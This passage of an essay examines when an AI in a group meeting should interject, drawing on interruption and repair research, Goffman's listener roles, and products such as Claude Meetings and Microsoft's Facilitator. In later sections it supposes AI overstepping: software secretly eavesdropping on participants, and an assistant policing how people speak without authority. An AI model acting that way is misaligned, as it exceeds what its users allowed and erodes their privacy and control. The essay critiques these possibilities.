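The order doesn't fit every stereotype, since Italians took longer to answer than English speakers. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* quotes a passage that puts the most common response time in every language between 0 and 200 milliseconds. In every language, people also answered faster when they were confirming what the question suggested, or when the questioner was looking at them.

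Stivers and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are only a matter of degree. They think people are so sensitive to tempo that a small difference feels dramatic, which could explain why visitors report that the locals never stop talking or take forever to reply. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an even shorter average gap between turns, 59 milliseconds.

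People who time their turns closely overlap sometimes, but usually not much. Levinson and Torreira's *Timing in turn-taking* found that in about 38 hours of English phone calls, both people were speaking for only 3.8% of the time. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a small listener response or a brief agreement.

These findings are strong evidence that all ten communities care whether people talk at once, but weaker evidence against Tannen's account. Someone who asks a yes-or-no question gives up the turn, whereas Tannen and Peter came in while David was still explaining something. Stivers and colleagues argue, from Dutch conversations, that questions and answers are a reasonable stand-in for turn-taking in general. But the time people take to answer a question doesn't show how much they like others to join in while they tell a story, and that could vary even if people everywhere prefer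 to change speakers without overlap.

Differences in silence can also mislead. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, such as refusals. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that in the Australian language Garrwa, the average gap between a question and its answer was 750 milliseconds, and about half of all silences lasted more than 900. A delay that sounds reluctant to an English speaker could be ordinary to a Garrwa speaker. However, the Garrwa average comes from only 62 questions, and the study advises caution about attributing the difference to culture.

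### Arguing with people one is close to

Even open disagreement can be friendly. In *Jewish Argument as Sociability* (1984), the linguist Deborah Schiffrin described Jewish speakers in Philadelphia who repeatedly disagreed, refused to adopt each other's views and competed for turns without being seriously in conflict. She argues that these disputes displayed their solidarity and protected their intimacy, perhaps because people who argue freely show that they trust the relationship to survive it. Li's scorers would have had to mark much of this talk as intrusive, since disagreement is one of the intrusive categories.

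Overlap is common in casual conversation between equals, especially friends, as Deng notes in the handbook entry *Overlap*. Takeda cites a 2007 study by Yuan, Liberman and Cieri that found more overlap between people who knew each other than between strangers. So if Ines and Tom have worked together for ten years, their eleven overlaps are less surprising than they would be between two people who met that morning.

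But closeness doesn't guarantee that people will enjoy overlap. When Tannen gave talks about her findings, couples with only one partner from Jewish New York were relieved to recognize themselves. Although they had presumably had years to get used to each other, the partner from elsewhere would complain of constant interruptions, while the New Yorker felt unjustly accused and thought the other was holding back.

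### Status and gender

In Li's study, doctors and patients did not differ overall in how much they interrupted across the four conditions, though one might expect people with more power to interrupt more. Canadians playing doctors to Chinese patients did make significantly more intrusive interruptions than the patients, and those with Canadian patients made no cooperative interruptions. The doctors were students, who may have been acting out what they thought doctors were like.

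Li also reviews studies of real consultations, which do not show doctors interrupting more than patients. In 50 videotaped hospital visits, Irish and Hall (1995) found that patients interrupted significantly more often than doctors. Patients mostly interrupted with statements, and doctors with questions. Krysko (1998) found similar rates for both in 36 conversations at a family practice, where doctors interrupted to manage the conversation and patients to say more about their symptoms. Asking questions is part of a doctor's job, so a question that interrupts a patient would seem odd if it came from another patient in the waiting room.

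Interruptions by a person with authority can still do more harm than a friend's, because that person can act on a misunderstanding in ways a friend cannot. Li quotes a Filipino immigrant in Canada who went to a doctor with severe stomach pain. The doctor decided that he had a mental health problem and, the man said, "kept interrupting me so I did not explain myself clearly". The man spent five days in the hospital.

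On average, men interrupt slightly more than women. Anderson and Leaper's *Meta-Analyses of Gender Effects on Conversational Interruption* (1998) combined 43 published studies and found a difference of about 0.15 of a standard deviation, which is conventionally negligible. In studies of intrusive interruptions alone, the difference was 0.33, which is still fairly small. Women may make relatively more cooperative interruptions, so counting both kinds together would hide part of the difference.

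Language Log's *Men interrupt more than women* discusses an informal count by an observer who noted 314 interruptions in 15 hours of conversations among groups of at least four people, or about one every three minutes. The observer made no recordings and could have missed some. Li's scorers found more than one a minute, but they watched pairs on video and used a different definition, so we can learn little about who interrupts more by comparing the two rates.

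### How listeners judge the same overlap

People who grew up speaking the same language can also judge the same overlap differently. In *The Perception of Overlapping Speech*, Hilton (2016) had 500 people evaluate overlapping speech in an experiment. A speaker's pitch and loudness affected their evaluations, but how much depended on each listener's conversational style and attitude to overlap. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the sound of overlaps without testing how listeners used it.

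Hilton's later dissertation, *What does an interruption sound like?*, found that listeners tended to hear an interruption when someone overlapped for a long time while speaking louder and faster. But the relation between what the two people were saying influenced listeners more than the amount of overlap did. In the abstract, reproduced in Zwicky's *If I might interrupt…* (2018), Hilton concludes that whether overlap is an interruption is "inherently subjective".

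The dissertation identified two groups of American English speakers, Stanford News (2018) reported. High-intensity speakers are generally uncomfortable with silence and see simultaneous talk as a sign of engagement. Low-intensity speakers find it rude and prefer one person to speak at a time. This division resembles the one at Tannen's dinner table, but identifying it doesn't require knowing the listeners' ancestry.

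Male listeners rated women who interrupted as ruder, less friendly and less intelligent than men who interrupted. An AI trained on listeners' ratings of rudeness could learn to treat a woman's interruption as worse than a man's, even if both came at the same point and said the same thing.

Hilton's listeners judged other people's conversations from audio clips. Friends who have talked over each other for years know things an outsider can't hear in a clip, which is probably another reason outsiders disagree. An AI on a call starts out more like Hilton's listeners than like the friends.

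### From group averages to individuals

Designers have a reasonable case for taking culture into account. Software that ignores it will still apply some standard of normal conversation, and that standard could easily be the low-intensity one. The software would then keep flagging the way people like Tannen and Peter talk. Knowing about high-involvement style would at least give designers another explanation for a lot of loud, fast overlap.

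Judging a person by a description of their group is dangerous. Tannen begins her article with a woman who asks a man how often his acting group works. He asks whether she means rehearsing or performing, and she answers "Both" the moment he finishes. He says her answer was like a bullet and asks whether her aggressiveness is why her marriage broke up. Tannen wanted to explain how this sort of misreading might give rise to the stereotype of the pushy New York Jew. Replacing that stereotype with a rule that New York Jews never mind being interrupted would misuse her work.

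Suppose software followed such a rule, treating every successful interruption between two Chinese speakers as cooperative and every one between two Canadians as intrusive. Going by Li's average rates, it would be wrong about roughly a fifth of the Chinese interruptions and more than a third of the Canadian ones, even in the conversations the rule is based on. It would probably do worse with different people, or with the same people doing something other than a medical role play.

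Gender would be an even weaker guide. If men's and women's rates of intrusive interruption both follow a bell curve and differ by 0.33 of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen man will interrupt more than a randomly chosen woman about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The software would also need to know which group each person belonged to, and guessing this from a name or an accent would add errors. Many people also belong to several groups. Sally had a Jewish father, but at the dinner she was one of the three who found the New Yorkers' pace difficult.

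Nationality is a weak clue to how someone takes being talked over, and it is better than no clue only as a guess that the software will readily abandon. A label applies to everything a person says, and the people it misdescribes may never find out why the software treats them differently. The label is also unnecessary once there is direct evidence. If Ines and Tom have talked over each other on earlier calls and gone on to build on each other's points, that history is better evidence about them than their nationalities are. If Tom usually stops and goes quiet when Ines comes in, that matters more than whether people from his country are supposed to enjoy overlap.

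Even then, Ruth, like David, may find it hard to get a word in on the call while Ines and Tom both enjoy the argument.

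## Which events in a conversation call for outside help?

If Ruth has trouble getting into the conversation, that would be a reason for the AI to step in, even if Ines and Tom need no help with their argument. Her five minutes of silence are only a cue, because she would be just as quiet if she agreed with Tom and had nothing to add. She may also have trouble without being silent, for example if she keeps saying "yes, but" and never gets any further.

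A designer who confuses the cue for stepping in with the reason for doing so may build an AI that removes the cue without addressing the reason. If the AI calls on Ruth whenever she has been quiet for five minutes, she will speak more often, but not necessarily about anything she wanted to say.

*ProACT* (2026), which concerns AI agents in group work, sets three conditions for speaking. The conversation has to contain evidence of a breakdown, the AI's contribution has to fit that breakdown, and it has to be likely to help the group without disrupting a productive discussion. If people are making progress or already fixing the trouble, the agent should stay silent. A similar test works for a wider range of reasons:

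| Possible reason | What an observer might notice | A harmless explanation | What people could do unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks the group for help | "Does anyone have the date?" | The question is rhetorical, or meant for one colleague | Answer it |
| A question goes unanswered | Silence, or a change of subject | Someone nodded, or is still thinking | Ask again, or name someone |
| The group is about to act on a factual error | A statement conflicts with a reliable record, and someone is about to use it | The record is out of date | Correct it, or check |
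| People misunderstand each other without noticing | Their remarks only make sense if they mean different things by the same word | They know, and are comparing two options | Notice an odd reply and ask about it |
| Deadlock | The same positions come back with nothing new | They are still testing the arguments, or enjoying them | Postpone, vote, or let someone else decide |
| Personal attack | Insults or mockery aimed at a person | Friends are teasing each other | Object, apologize, or take the person's side |
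| Someone repeatedly fails to get a turn | Several abandoned starts by the same person | Somebody else made the point first | Make room for them |
| A person is in danger | Threats, cries, or fearful obedience | A joke, or a film playing in the room | Leave or call for help, if it is safe |

### How people get help from each other

Kendrick and Drew (2016), in *Recruitment*, studied about 300 cases of people seeking or giving help in videos of friends, relatives and colleagues. They arrange the ways this happens from the most explicit to the least:

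- A request: Graham has rolled a cigarette but has nothing to light it with, so he asks Daniel to pass some matches.
- A report of trouble: Kerry complains about having to eat in front of the researchers' camera, and James offers to turn it off for a while.
- An alert: Travis says "oh god" as he tries to sign a form on his knee. Kevin looks over and offers him a stack of papers to lean on.
- A visible difficulty: Mark tilts his head to look at a picture that is upside down from his side of the table, and Rachael holds the book up for him.
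- A difficulty that someone foresees: Becky gets up to answer her phone, and Shannon starts to move her chair out of the way before Becky reaches it.

Only the request obliges the other person to help. The other four give people an opportunity to help, but people have to work out what would help and can guess wrong, as when Travis turns Kevin down with "no. I'll cope".

If Karl asks everyone on a call for the delivery date, they all know what he needs, and the AI could reasonably tell him. A muttered "oh god" over his notes is harder to interpret, because he may have lost the file or be reacting to something unrelated to the call.

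People also tend to try things themselves before they ask. At a barbecue, Alison stops with a hand on her chin and looks around for about two seconds until she spots the lighter she wants. An AI that pointed it out as soon as she frowned would have been correct but barely helped her. Missing this kind of difficulty also usually does little harm, because the person can still ask. Liz rubs her lip while sitting with Charlotte, gets no offer of help, and then asks to borrow some moisturizer.

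Kendrick and Drew use "recruitment" only for help with practical troubles of the moment, so their examples don't show how people get help with an insult or a misunderstanding. They also don't explain why people hold back. In one example, Kevin watched Travis struggle for about 0.6 seconds before offering anything. Kendrick and Drew think helpers follow principles that nobody has yet described.

Whether an unanswered question calls for outside help depends partly on who was supposed to answer it. If Ines asks Ruth something and Ruth says nothing, it's still Ruth's turn to answer. If Karl asks everyone for the date while Ines and Tom keep arguing, no one in particular is responsible for answering. He may still need the date, or he may have already found it in the plan.

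### Letting people correct themselves

Researchers know much more about how people hold back from correcting each other. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), showed why speakers mostly correct themselves. "Preference" here refers to how conversation is organized, not what the speakers want.

The speaker gets the first chances to begin a repair, during the turn that contains the trouble and just after it, before anyone else starts talking. The listener can begin one in the next turn, and the original speaker gets another chance in the turn after that. Nearly all repairs begin in one of these three turns.

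Listeners give speakers a chance to correct themselves first. They let the speaker finish and often wait a little longer. In one recording, somebody says that a store has terra cotta floors, pauses, and then corrects the mistake without help: "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo."

When listeners do act, they mostly point to the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they obviously know the answer. A boy called Steven, playing water tag, counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he has finished and says, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the mistake. Nancy then says only "Eleven?" and he gets it right.

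The AI could do the same by asking Tom, "The 21st?" Tom could then correct himself, or explain that the client moved the date yesterday and the plan is outdated. A question therefore also protects the group from the AI's errors.

People sometimes make the correction themselves, but they often soften it or turn it into a joke. When Ben tells his friends to listen to the pigeons, Bill says, "Quail, I think." Ben considers this and decides it is a pigeon after all, so Bill was right to hedge.

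Schegloff and colleagues suggest that blunt corrections are rare because people tend to hear them as disagreement. Anyone who understood a remark well enough to correct it could have simply replied to it, so correcting it seems like a choice to object. If the AI said "Actually, it's 12 March", it might therefore sound as though it were taking a side about the testing, since the date affects how much time there is for it.

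The main exception they noticed is adults talking to children, and perhaps to anyone still learning something. They based this on casual observation and a limited amount of recorded talk. If they are right, an AI that bluntly corrects Tom treats him as a beginner.

They also found obvious errors that nobody corrected, and the conversations carried on well. So a false statement is a poor reason to step in unless something depends on it. Tom's date matters because Karl is writing it down and people will plan around it.

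### When to wait a turn or two

Suppose that four times out of five, somebody in the meeting would correct an error like Tom's within the next two turns. Over five such errors, an AI that always spoke at once would make four unnecessary remarks, while one that waited two turns would speak only once, slightly late. Waiting is better unless the delay in that one case does more harm than the four unnecessary remarks.

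The four-in-five figure is invented, and Schegloff and colleagues give no rate for meetings. But the three turns they describe suggest how long an AI should wait. If Tom has had another turn and nobody has questioned the date, the usual opportunities have passed, and the AI has little reason to wait for a fourth. Oh and colleagues built a similar delay into Jarvis.

The extra turns also provide evidence. If Tom says something harsh to Ines, her reply will help show whether she took it as an insult. Wang and colleagues found that current models often step in too early. The right moment varied between participants and conversations, so no fixed delay will suit everyone.

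In one prompt, *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI agents in negotiations, tells the model to hold off until it has "the full evidence" and asks whether it should wait for more conversation. The same prompt gives every five to seven turns as the ideal frequency for stepping in. This undermines the instruction to hold off, because a group might go thirty turns without needing anything.

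Waiting works badly in several situations:

- Someone is about to act. If Karl says he is sending the notes now, the next turn may be too late.
- Nobody else knows. If only the AI has read the project plan, the others have no way to correct Tom.
- Nobody has noticed the problem, so nobody is trying to fix it.
- The person who could fix it can't get a turn. Ruth gains nothing from two more turns of Ines and Tom.
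- Somebody is in danger.

### Misunderstandings that nobody has noticed

Suppose Ines and Tom both talk about "shorter testing". Ines means running fewer tests, while Tom means running all of them in less time. She lists tests to drop, and he talks about weekend work. They might go on like this for ten minutes, each finding the other unreasonable.

People are usually good at clearing up misunderstandings once they notice them. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* compared conversations in 12 languages from five continents and found the same basic system in all of them, in which a listener signals a problem and the speaker fixes it. But a listener can't signal a problem she hasn't noticed, and Ines thinks she has understood Tom.

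A third person can help by explaining one person's words to another, which conversation analysts call brokering. *Across languages and cultures* (Bolden, 2012) describes it in Russian-American immigrant families, where some relatives know more of one language or culture than others. A broker might translate a remark or put it more simply. In the meeting, the AI could ask whether "shorter" means fewer tests or less time, without having to decide who was right about the testing.

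*Appealing to a Broker* (Greer, 2015) gives an example from a dinner conversation. Shin, a Japanese student, is staying with a family in Seattle. The mother asks him whether people at Japanese baseball games eat the same food as Americans do, and he says yes. She seems to suspect that he has misunderstood and asks again, "We eat the same food?" Shin turns to the father, who breaks the question into smaller parts and mentions the Hanshin Tigers, a Japanese team. Shin then changes his answer to no. If the mother had accepted his first answer, neither of them would have noticed the misunderstanding.

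Greer suspects that Shin still hadn't fully understood after the explanation, because Shin went on to talk about his own eating habits instead of Japanese customs. The family didn't pursue it, whereas an AI that insisted on complete understanding would have kept the conversation on stadium food for longer.

A broker can also end up replacing the person they are helping. The daughter, Jeni, asks Shin where he got his cheeseburger. Shin looks at the father and quietly repeats part of her question. Jeni then asks the father, who gives her the answer, and Shin loses his chance to reply.

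Greer counted 18 cases of brokering in about two hours of conversation, all involving one student and one family. In the cases described in detail, Shin asks for help mainly by looking at the father, which a microphone would not pick up.

### Deadlock, insults and being shut out

These reasons depend more on what people want. Ines and Tom may repeat themselves because they are stuck, or because each is trying to find out which objection the other really cares about. Deborah Schiffrin studied Jewish speakers in Philadelphia who could disagree at length for pleasure. Ines and Tom could also leave the question until tomorrow, or ask Ruth, who runs the tests. A deadlock is a much better reason to step in if they need a decision today and have no way to reach one.

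Insults are difficult to judge from the words alone. "You have never understood testing" criticizes Ines, while "this plan is ridiculous" criticizes only the plan, but old friends say worse things to each other fondly. A transcript of Dick's centipede joke would look like a man mocking his wife when she was already upset. Her laughter might show that she wasn't insulted, though people also laugh to get past an insult. If Ines asks Tom to stop and he carries on, a harmless explanation is much less likely. Even then, Karl could object before the AI does.

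The important evidence about Ruth would be that she tried to speak. If she has said "the tests on Friday" three times and stopped each time because Tom kept talking, she probably has something to say about Friday's tests. Unmuting and then muting again would be weaker evidence, because Ines may have made Ruth's point for her.

Ruth can need help even if Ines and Tom are doing nothing wrong. They may be so absorbed in the argument that they haven't heard her start to speak, so they are unlikely to make room for her. If Karl has noticed, it would be better for him to ask, "Ruth, were you going to say something?" than for the AI to do it.

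### The reasons that DiscussLLM teaches

Researchers who train an AI to step in have to choose which reasons to include in its examples. Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025), in *DiscussLLM*, chose five, and *When2Speak* uses the same ones:

| Type | What the AI contributes | Share in When2Speak |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and reframing | Brings several viewpoints together | 35.7% |
| Data provision | Supplies relevant facts | 24.4% |
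| Factual correction | Corrects a false claim | 17.2% |
| Source identification | Points to somewhere people can check | 13.3% |
| Concept definition | Explains a term | 9.3% |

To make the DiscussLLM conversations, Patel and colleagues took questions from Yahoo! Answers. They had a language model invent a setting for each question and choose one of the five types. The model then wrote a discussion among two to six people, with a clear opening for an AI called Nexus, which had to speak exactly once. This produced about 88,000 samples.

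So somebody needed the AI in every one of these conversations. A model trained on them has many examples of waiting for the right moment to speak, but none of conversations in which it should stay silent throughout. The people in them were also written to welcome the AI's help.

In one example, a group is discussing why the American emergency number is 911. Emily says that AT&T operators chose it because it was easy to remember. Mike and Sarah have heard that it came from a distress signal on the Titanic. Nexus immediately corrects them, and Emily thanks it. By the reasoning above, Nexus should have waited, because Emily had already given a good part of its answer and might have defended it if she had been given a turn, and nobody was about to act on the answer.

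All five types are about information. They could cover Tom's date, Karl's unanswered question and the confusion over "shorter testing", and a good synthesis might help with a deadlock. None covers insults, danger, or someone who can't get a turn. *When2Speak* says its mix of types reflects natural patterns in group discussions, but these figures can't measure how often people are shut out, because there is no label for it.

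A sensible argument for starting with information is that a model's answer about a date is much easier to check than its opinion that Tom is bullying Ines, and an error about the date is easier to take back. But a system trained only on factual examples will learn nothing about whether to protect Ines, even if it becomes very good at correcting factual errors.

### What bystanders do in public fights

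People often step in when strangers fight. Psychologists have long studied the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help in an emergency if others are present. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) measured how often anyone helps at all, using 219 clips from street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. The conflicts ranged from animated disagreements to serious violence.

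In 90.9% of the clips, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim. They made calming gestures, stood between the people fighting, pulled an aggressor away or comforted someone. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about 10%. The rates in the three cities did not differ significantly.

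Earlier estimates were lower. Studies in which observers watched bar fights in person found calming interventions in 26% to 40% of cases, and one study of police files found attempts to mediate in 11%. Philpot and colleagues argue that video records actions that these methods miss, which seems likely when a dozen people are moving around in a fight.

This is good evidence against a general rule that outsiders should mind their own business, but much weaker evidence that a machine should interrupt an argument. The clips came from busy central districts full of bars and restaurants. The footage had no sound, so the researchers could see someone hold a man back but couldn't hear what was said, whereas an AI with only a microphone could hear the argument but not see it. The researchers also counted attempts to help without measuring whether they worked.

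If anything, the result is a reason for an AI to wait when other people are around, because one of them will probably act. The bystanders on the call are Ruth and Karl, who know Ines and Tom. In a private conversation between two people, there may be nobody else to help.

### When someone is in danger

A conversation can be dangerous without anyone raising their voice. A person who calmly says "you know what happens if you tell them" may be more dangerous than two colleagues shouting about a delivery date. A person frightened by the threat may also be quiet and agree with everything.

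In *Asking for help without asking for help*, Stokoe and Richardson (2023) studied 192 calls to a British police service. They explain that victims of domestic violence may be unable to ask for help directly because the attacker could overhear them. Call-takers also have to recognize which calls are genuine. *How to get emergency help from the police without asking for it* points out that a silent call may come from someone in immediate danger who can't speak, or it may be a prank or an accidental dial.

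An AI listening to an ordinary conversation has even less evidence. Someone who phones the police may at least be asking for help. If a woman on a work call says "yes, I'm nearly finished" to a man off camera, she may be afraid of him or just late for dinner.

A single conversation may also be too short to show the danger. Socialcaretalk's *Role of the police in domestic violence and abuse* describes the British offense of coercive control, introduced in 2015, which treats abuse as a pattern of controlling behavior instead of separate incidents. An AI might take "Remember what we agreed" for an ordinary reminder, when it could be a threat to someone who knows what happened last time.

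Waiting loses most of its usual advantages here, because the person at risk may not be able to correct anything, object or ask again, and there may be no third person. But if the AI says aloud that it has heard a threat, the person making the threat hears this too, and may blame the victim or take the device away. A message in a shared chat has the same problem, and even a private message is unsafe if someone else is watching the screen.

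Emergency call-takers have ways around this. The IAED Journal, a publication for emergency dispatchers, advises them to ask a caller in danger questions that need only a yes or no, or to have the caller tap on the phone. On an ordinary call, other people in the room can hear the caller's "yes" but not the question, whereas they would hear both if an AI asked "Are you in danger?" through a loudspeaker.

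## What gives an AI the right to speak up?

Even a listener who correctly sees that people need help may not be the right one to offer it. Suppose Tom is in a café and wrongly gives the delivery date as 21 March, and a stranger at the next table has seen the project plan. The stranger could correct him as accurately as Ruth could, but Tom would thank Ruth and wonder why the stranger was listening. People on a call can react to an AI as Tom would to Ruth or to the stranger, depending on who brought it there and what the others think it is for.

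### Four kinds of listener

The sociologist Erving Goffman drew the relevant distinctions in the essay *Footing*, which appeared in the book *Forms of Talk* in 1981. Goffman thought that the word "hearer" runs together two things, being able to hear a conversation and having a recognized place in it. People with such a place are ratified participants, even if they have stopped listening. Others may catch every word and have no place in it at all. Four of Goffman's positions matter here:

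- An addressed participant is the person the speaker is talking to, and usually the one who should reply. The AI holds this position for a moment when Karl asks it for the delivery date, so its answer doesn't count as stepping in.
- An unaddressed participant belongs to the conversation, but the current remark is for somebody else. Ruth is one while Ines and Tom argue. An AI that all four have accepted as a member of the meeting is another, and it may speak when the floor is open to anyone.
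- A known bystander is someone the participants know to be within earshot, such as a waiter or a taxi driver. People expect bystanders to act as if they weren't following. An AI is in this position if everyone has seen its name on the call but thinks of it as a tape recorder.
- An eavesdropper listens in secret, as an AI would if Tom ran it on his laptop without telling the others.

A company can't settle which of these positions its AI holds by displaying an icon, because the position depends on how people treat the AI. If nobody has spoken to the AI for half an hour, Ines may have forgotten it is there. A comment from it on her argument with Tom would then startle her, as a taxi driver's opinion on her marriage would.

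Bystanders sometimes speak up. A waiter needs only an "excuse me" to tell a customer that she has left her card on the table, but he would need a far better reason to join in her argument. By the same standard, an AI that people regard as a tape recorder could reasonably post the line from the project plan in the chat, but it would be presumptuous to tell Ines and Tom to slow down.

The position also affects how people react to a private message. Side conversations between participants are ordinary in meetings, so few people would object if a colleague messaged Ruth to ask whether she wanted to speak. But if Ines and Tom think of the AI as equipment, they may feel that something outside the conversation has been talking to Ruth behind their backs.

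An eavesdropping AI can't say anything to the group without revealing that it is listening. It could show Tom the right date on his screen, and he would appear to have remembered it. That would help the meeting, but a machine would still have listened to the other three without their knowledge.

### Who invited it?

If Karl added the AI to help with his notes, it has good grounds to tell him privately that the date in them is wrong. He can't authorize it to ask Ruth why she has gone quiet, because her silence isn't a matter he can delegate. The fact that the others stayed on the call after they saw the AI's name is weak evidence of consent, since they may have to attend and leaving could be their only way to refuse.

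An invitation from all four is better, but it covers only the purpose they had in mind. People who invited the AI to correct their dates haven't asked it to mediate. Ines might also welcome corrections among colleagues but hate them in front of a client, and a fifth person who joins after twenty minutes hasn't agreed to anything. Since nobody can foresee all this at the start, a quick way to silence the AI is probably more useful than a careful agreement beforehand.

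An employer has authority over meetings. It can require an agenda and a chair, and forbid abuse, so it could argue that an AI that protects people's turns just does a chair's job for less money. But employees can't easily refuse the AI, and its remarks will sound different to them from a colleague's. Goffman divided the speaker's role, like the hearer's, into parts. One person may say the words, another may choose them, and the words may express the position of a third person or a group. When Karl tells Tom to let Ruth finish, Karl fills all three roles. When software installed by the company tells him the same thing, Tom may reasonably think it speaks for the company, and wonder whether his manager will read about it. He might not mind the same remark from a tool that the four of them had picked themselves.

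The employer's authority also covers only its staff, not a client on the call or a husband talking in the background.

### Claude Meetings

Claude Meetings, which Anthropic announced in beta in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta*), mostly waits for people to address it. For now it works only in Google Meet, on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. Claude appears as a visible participant and posts a notice in the call's chat when it joins. People can ask it questions aloud or in the chat, and by default it answers in writing.

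Claude takes notes and lists action items, but in Anthropic's examples of more ambitious work, a user first tells it to start a document or asks what last year's event cost. Claude is then what Goffman calls an addressed participant, so there is little difficulty about whether it may speak.

One person can bring Claude into a call, either by adding it or by turning on a setting that makes it join automatically. Anthropic leaves it to users to make sure beforehand that everyone is "OK with being transcribed". Claude saves a transcript, a summary and descriptions of the screen, but no audio.

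Anthropic is stricter about each person's files and other connected tools. Claude asks for that person's permission before using them, and it checks who is speaking every time a request is made aloud. So Karl's agreement would not let Claude use Ruth's files, though his invitation could be enough to have her words written down.

By default, Claude stays out of a call if someone from outside the organization is on the invitation, and leaves if an outsider joins partway through. An administrator can change this. Claude then posts its notice in the chat on calls with guests but doesn't reply there, and the notes and transcript include what the guests say.

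### Facilitator in Microsoft Teams

Facilitator, an AI agent for Teams meetings, comes closer to stepping in. According to a Microsoft support page, it prompts people to define their goals if it finds no agenda, alerts them when the meeting overruns, and tags absent colleagues in the chat after others have mentioned them several times. The page lists no feature for someone who is present but can't get a turn to speak.

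Microsoft plans to have Facilitator answer questions that nobody put to it. According to a notice to administrators published on 29 June and updated on 12 November (Microsoft, 2026), Facilitator will look for participants who ask a question or express uncertainty, then search the web and post an answer in the meeting chat. For example, it would answer a factual question that no one else answers. Microsoft has postponed the start of the worldwide release from mid-December to mid-February 2027.

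Microsoft says its AI will typically answer less than once per meeting, and only questions that fit the agenda and the discussion. This is admirably restrained compared with the ProMediate prompt, which suggested stepping in every five to seven turns. Microsoft's AI also wouldn't correct Tom's mistake, since he sounded certain and a web search wouldn't find the project's delivery date.

Microsoft's own descriptions differ on whether Facilitator asks before it answers. In the administrators' notice, it posts the answer directly. In a roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026), updated one day later, it first offers to find an answer and waits for a participant to select "Yes". The second version is easier to defend because someone has asked for the answer. It takes one click, although one person is still deciding for everyone who reads the chat.

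Facilitator is off unless someone with a paid Copilot license adds it to the meeting. The other participants don't need a license to receive its answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft Teams has a slightly creepy new feature* (2026) reports observers' privacy concerns and Microsoft's reply that the tool is off by default. That default protects the person who decides whether to turn the tool on more than it protects the other participants.

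According to the administrators' notice, users can stop the answers at any time by removing Facilitator. But Microsoft's support page explains that only organizers and presenters using Teams on the web or a desktop computer can turn it on or off during a meeting. Asböck (2026), in *New Meeting AI toggle to control Copilot and Facilitator in Microsoft Teams*, describes a newer switch for all meeting AI that only organizers and presenters with a Copilot license can use. If Ruth were an ordinary attendee, she would have to ask an organizer or presenter to remove Facilitator, quite possibly the person who had added it.

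Facilitator's new answers will also work in meetings with outsiders, which Claude stays out of by default. According to the support page, those outsiders can't see all of Facilitator's live updates in the chat and notes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies also publish general guidance on how their models should behave. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), much depends on who counts as a principal, meaning someone whose instructions Claude should weigh. The Decoder explains that principals include Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Other people can be part of a conversation without being principals. When someone asks Claude to interpret, for example, they are a principal and the person they are talking to is not. Claude should treat that second person with decency and care, but need not follow their instructions.

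A conversation can have several users at once, and an operator can give them authority over different matters. Karl is clearly a user if he added Claude to the call, and Ruth becomes one if she asks it something. If she never speaks to it, her status is less clear.

The constitution gives reasons both for and against unrequested help. Claude should by default share relevant information even if the user didn't ask for it, which favors telling Karl about the date. Anthropic also wants Claude to take special care not to cause harm itself, but thinks Claude's role should put many limits on stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to address. That counts against policing how Tom talks to Ines. So does the constitution's emphasis on autonomy, which includes treating users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

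When life is at risk, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information, even if an operator has instructed otherwise. Anthropic wrote this rule with users who are talking to Claude in mind, and the rule gives little guidance about a frightened person whom Claude only overhears.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". Under the 2025 text, the assistant should also be forthcoming with relevant information, protect people's privacy, and keep to an agreed scope when it acts on its own. OpenAI is blunter than Anthropic about assistants that step in unasked. The assistant should pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and OpenAI specifically rules out acting as an enforcer of law or morality. An assistant that decided on its own to make Tom behave would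 probably break that rule, unless someone with authority over the meeting had asked it to.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The 29 October entry in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists further guidance on subjects including human intent, oversight and memory.

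Neither Anthropic's January text nor OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a rule for when a model may interrupt a conversation between people. The Spec's guidance on interruptions covers only what the assistant should do when a user interrupts it. A designer can extend the general principles to a meeting, as above, but two sensible designers could build quite different software.

### When the trigger itself is illegal

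Some triggers for stepping in are unlawful even when people welcome the AI. The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

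The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice or face. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban is also limited to inferences from biometric data, so software that detects anger in the wording of an email falls outside it. A trigger that used only the words of a transcript would probably fall outside it too. But the guidelines also give an example close to the invented meeting, a system that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls from voices and images. The Commission considers this system prohibited even though its purposes include preventing conflict.

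Merely noticing that someone has raised their voice is not emotion recognition, as the Act's preamble explains, unless the software uses this to infer an emotion. So the AI may register that Tom got louder, but it may not conclude that he is angry. This makes the overlap counter from the invented meeting legally awkward. Counting eleven overlaps is only measurement. However, the designers chose the count to stand in for hostility, and a regulator could reasonably call that an inference about how Ines and Tom feel. (Whether such inferences are any good is a separate problem.)

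The exceptions are narrow. In the guidelines, safety means protecting life and health, and general monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify. Software that detected fear in the voices of staff at risk of assault would be more likely to qualify. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires disclosure. For example, a counselor who used an emotion recognition app with a couple would have to tell them about it.

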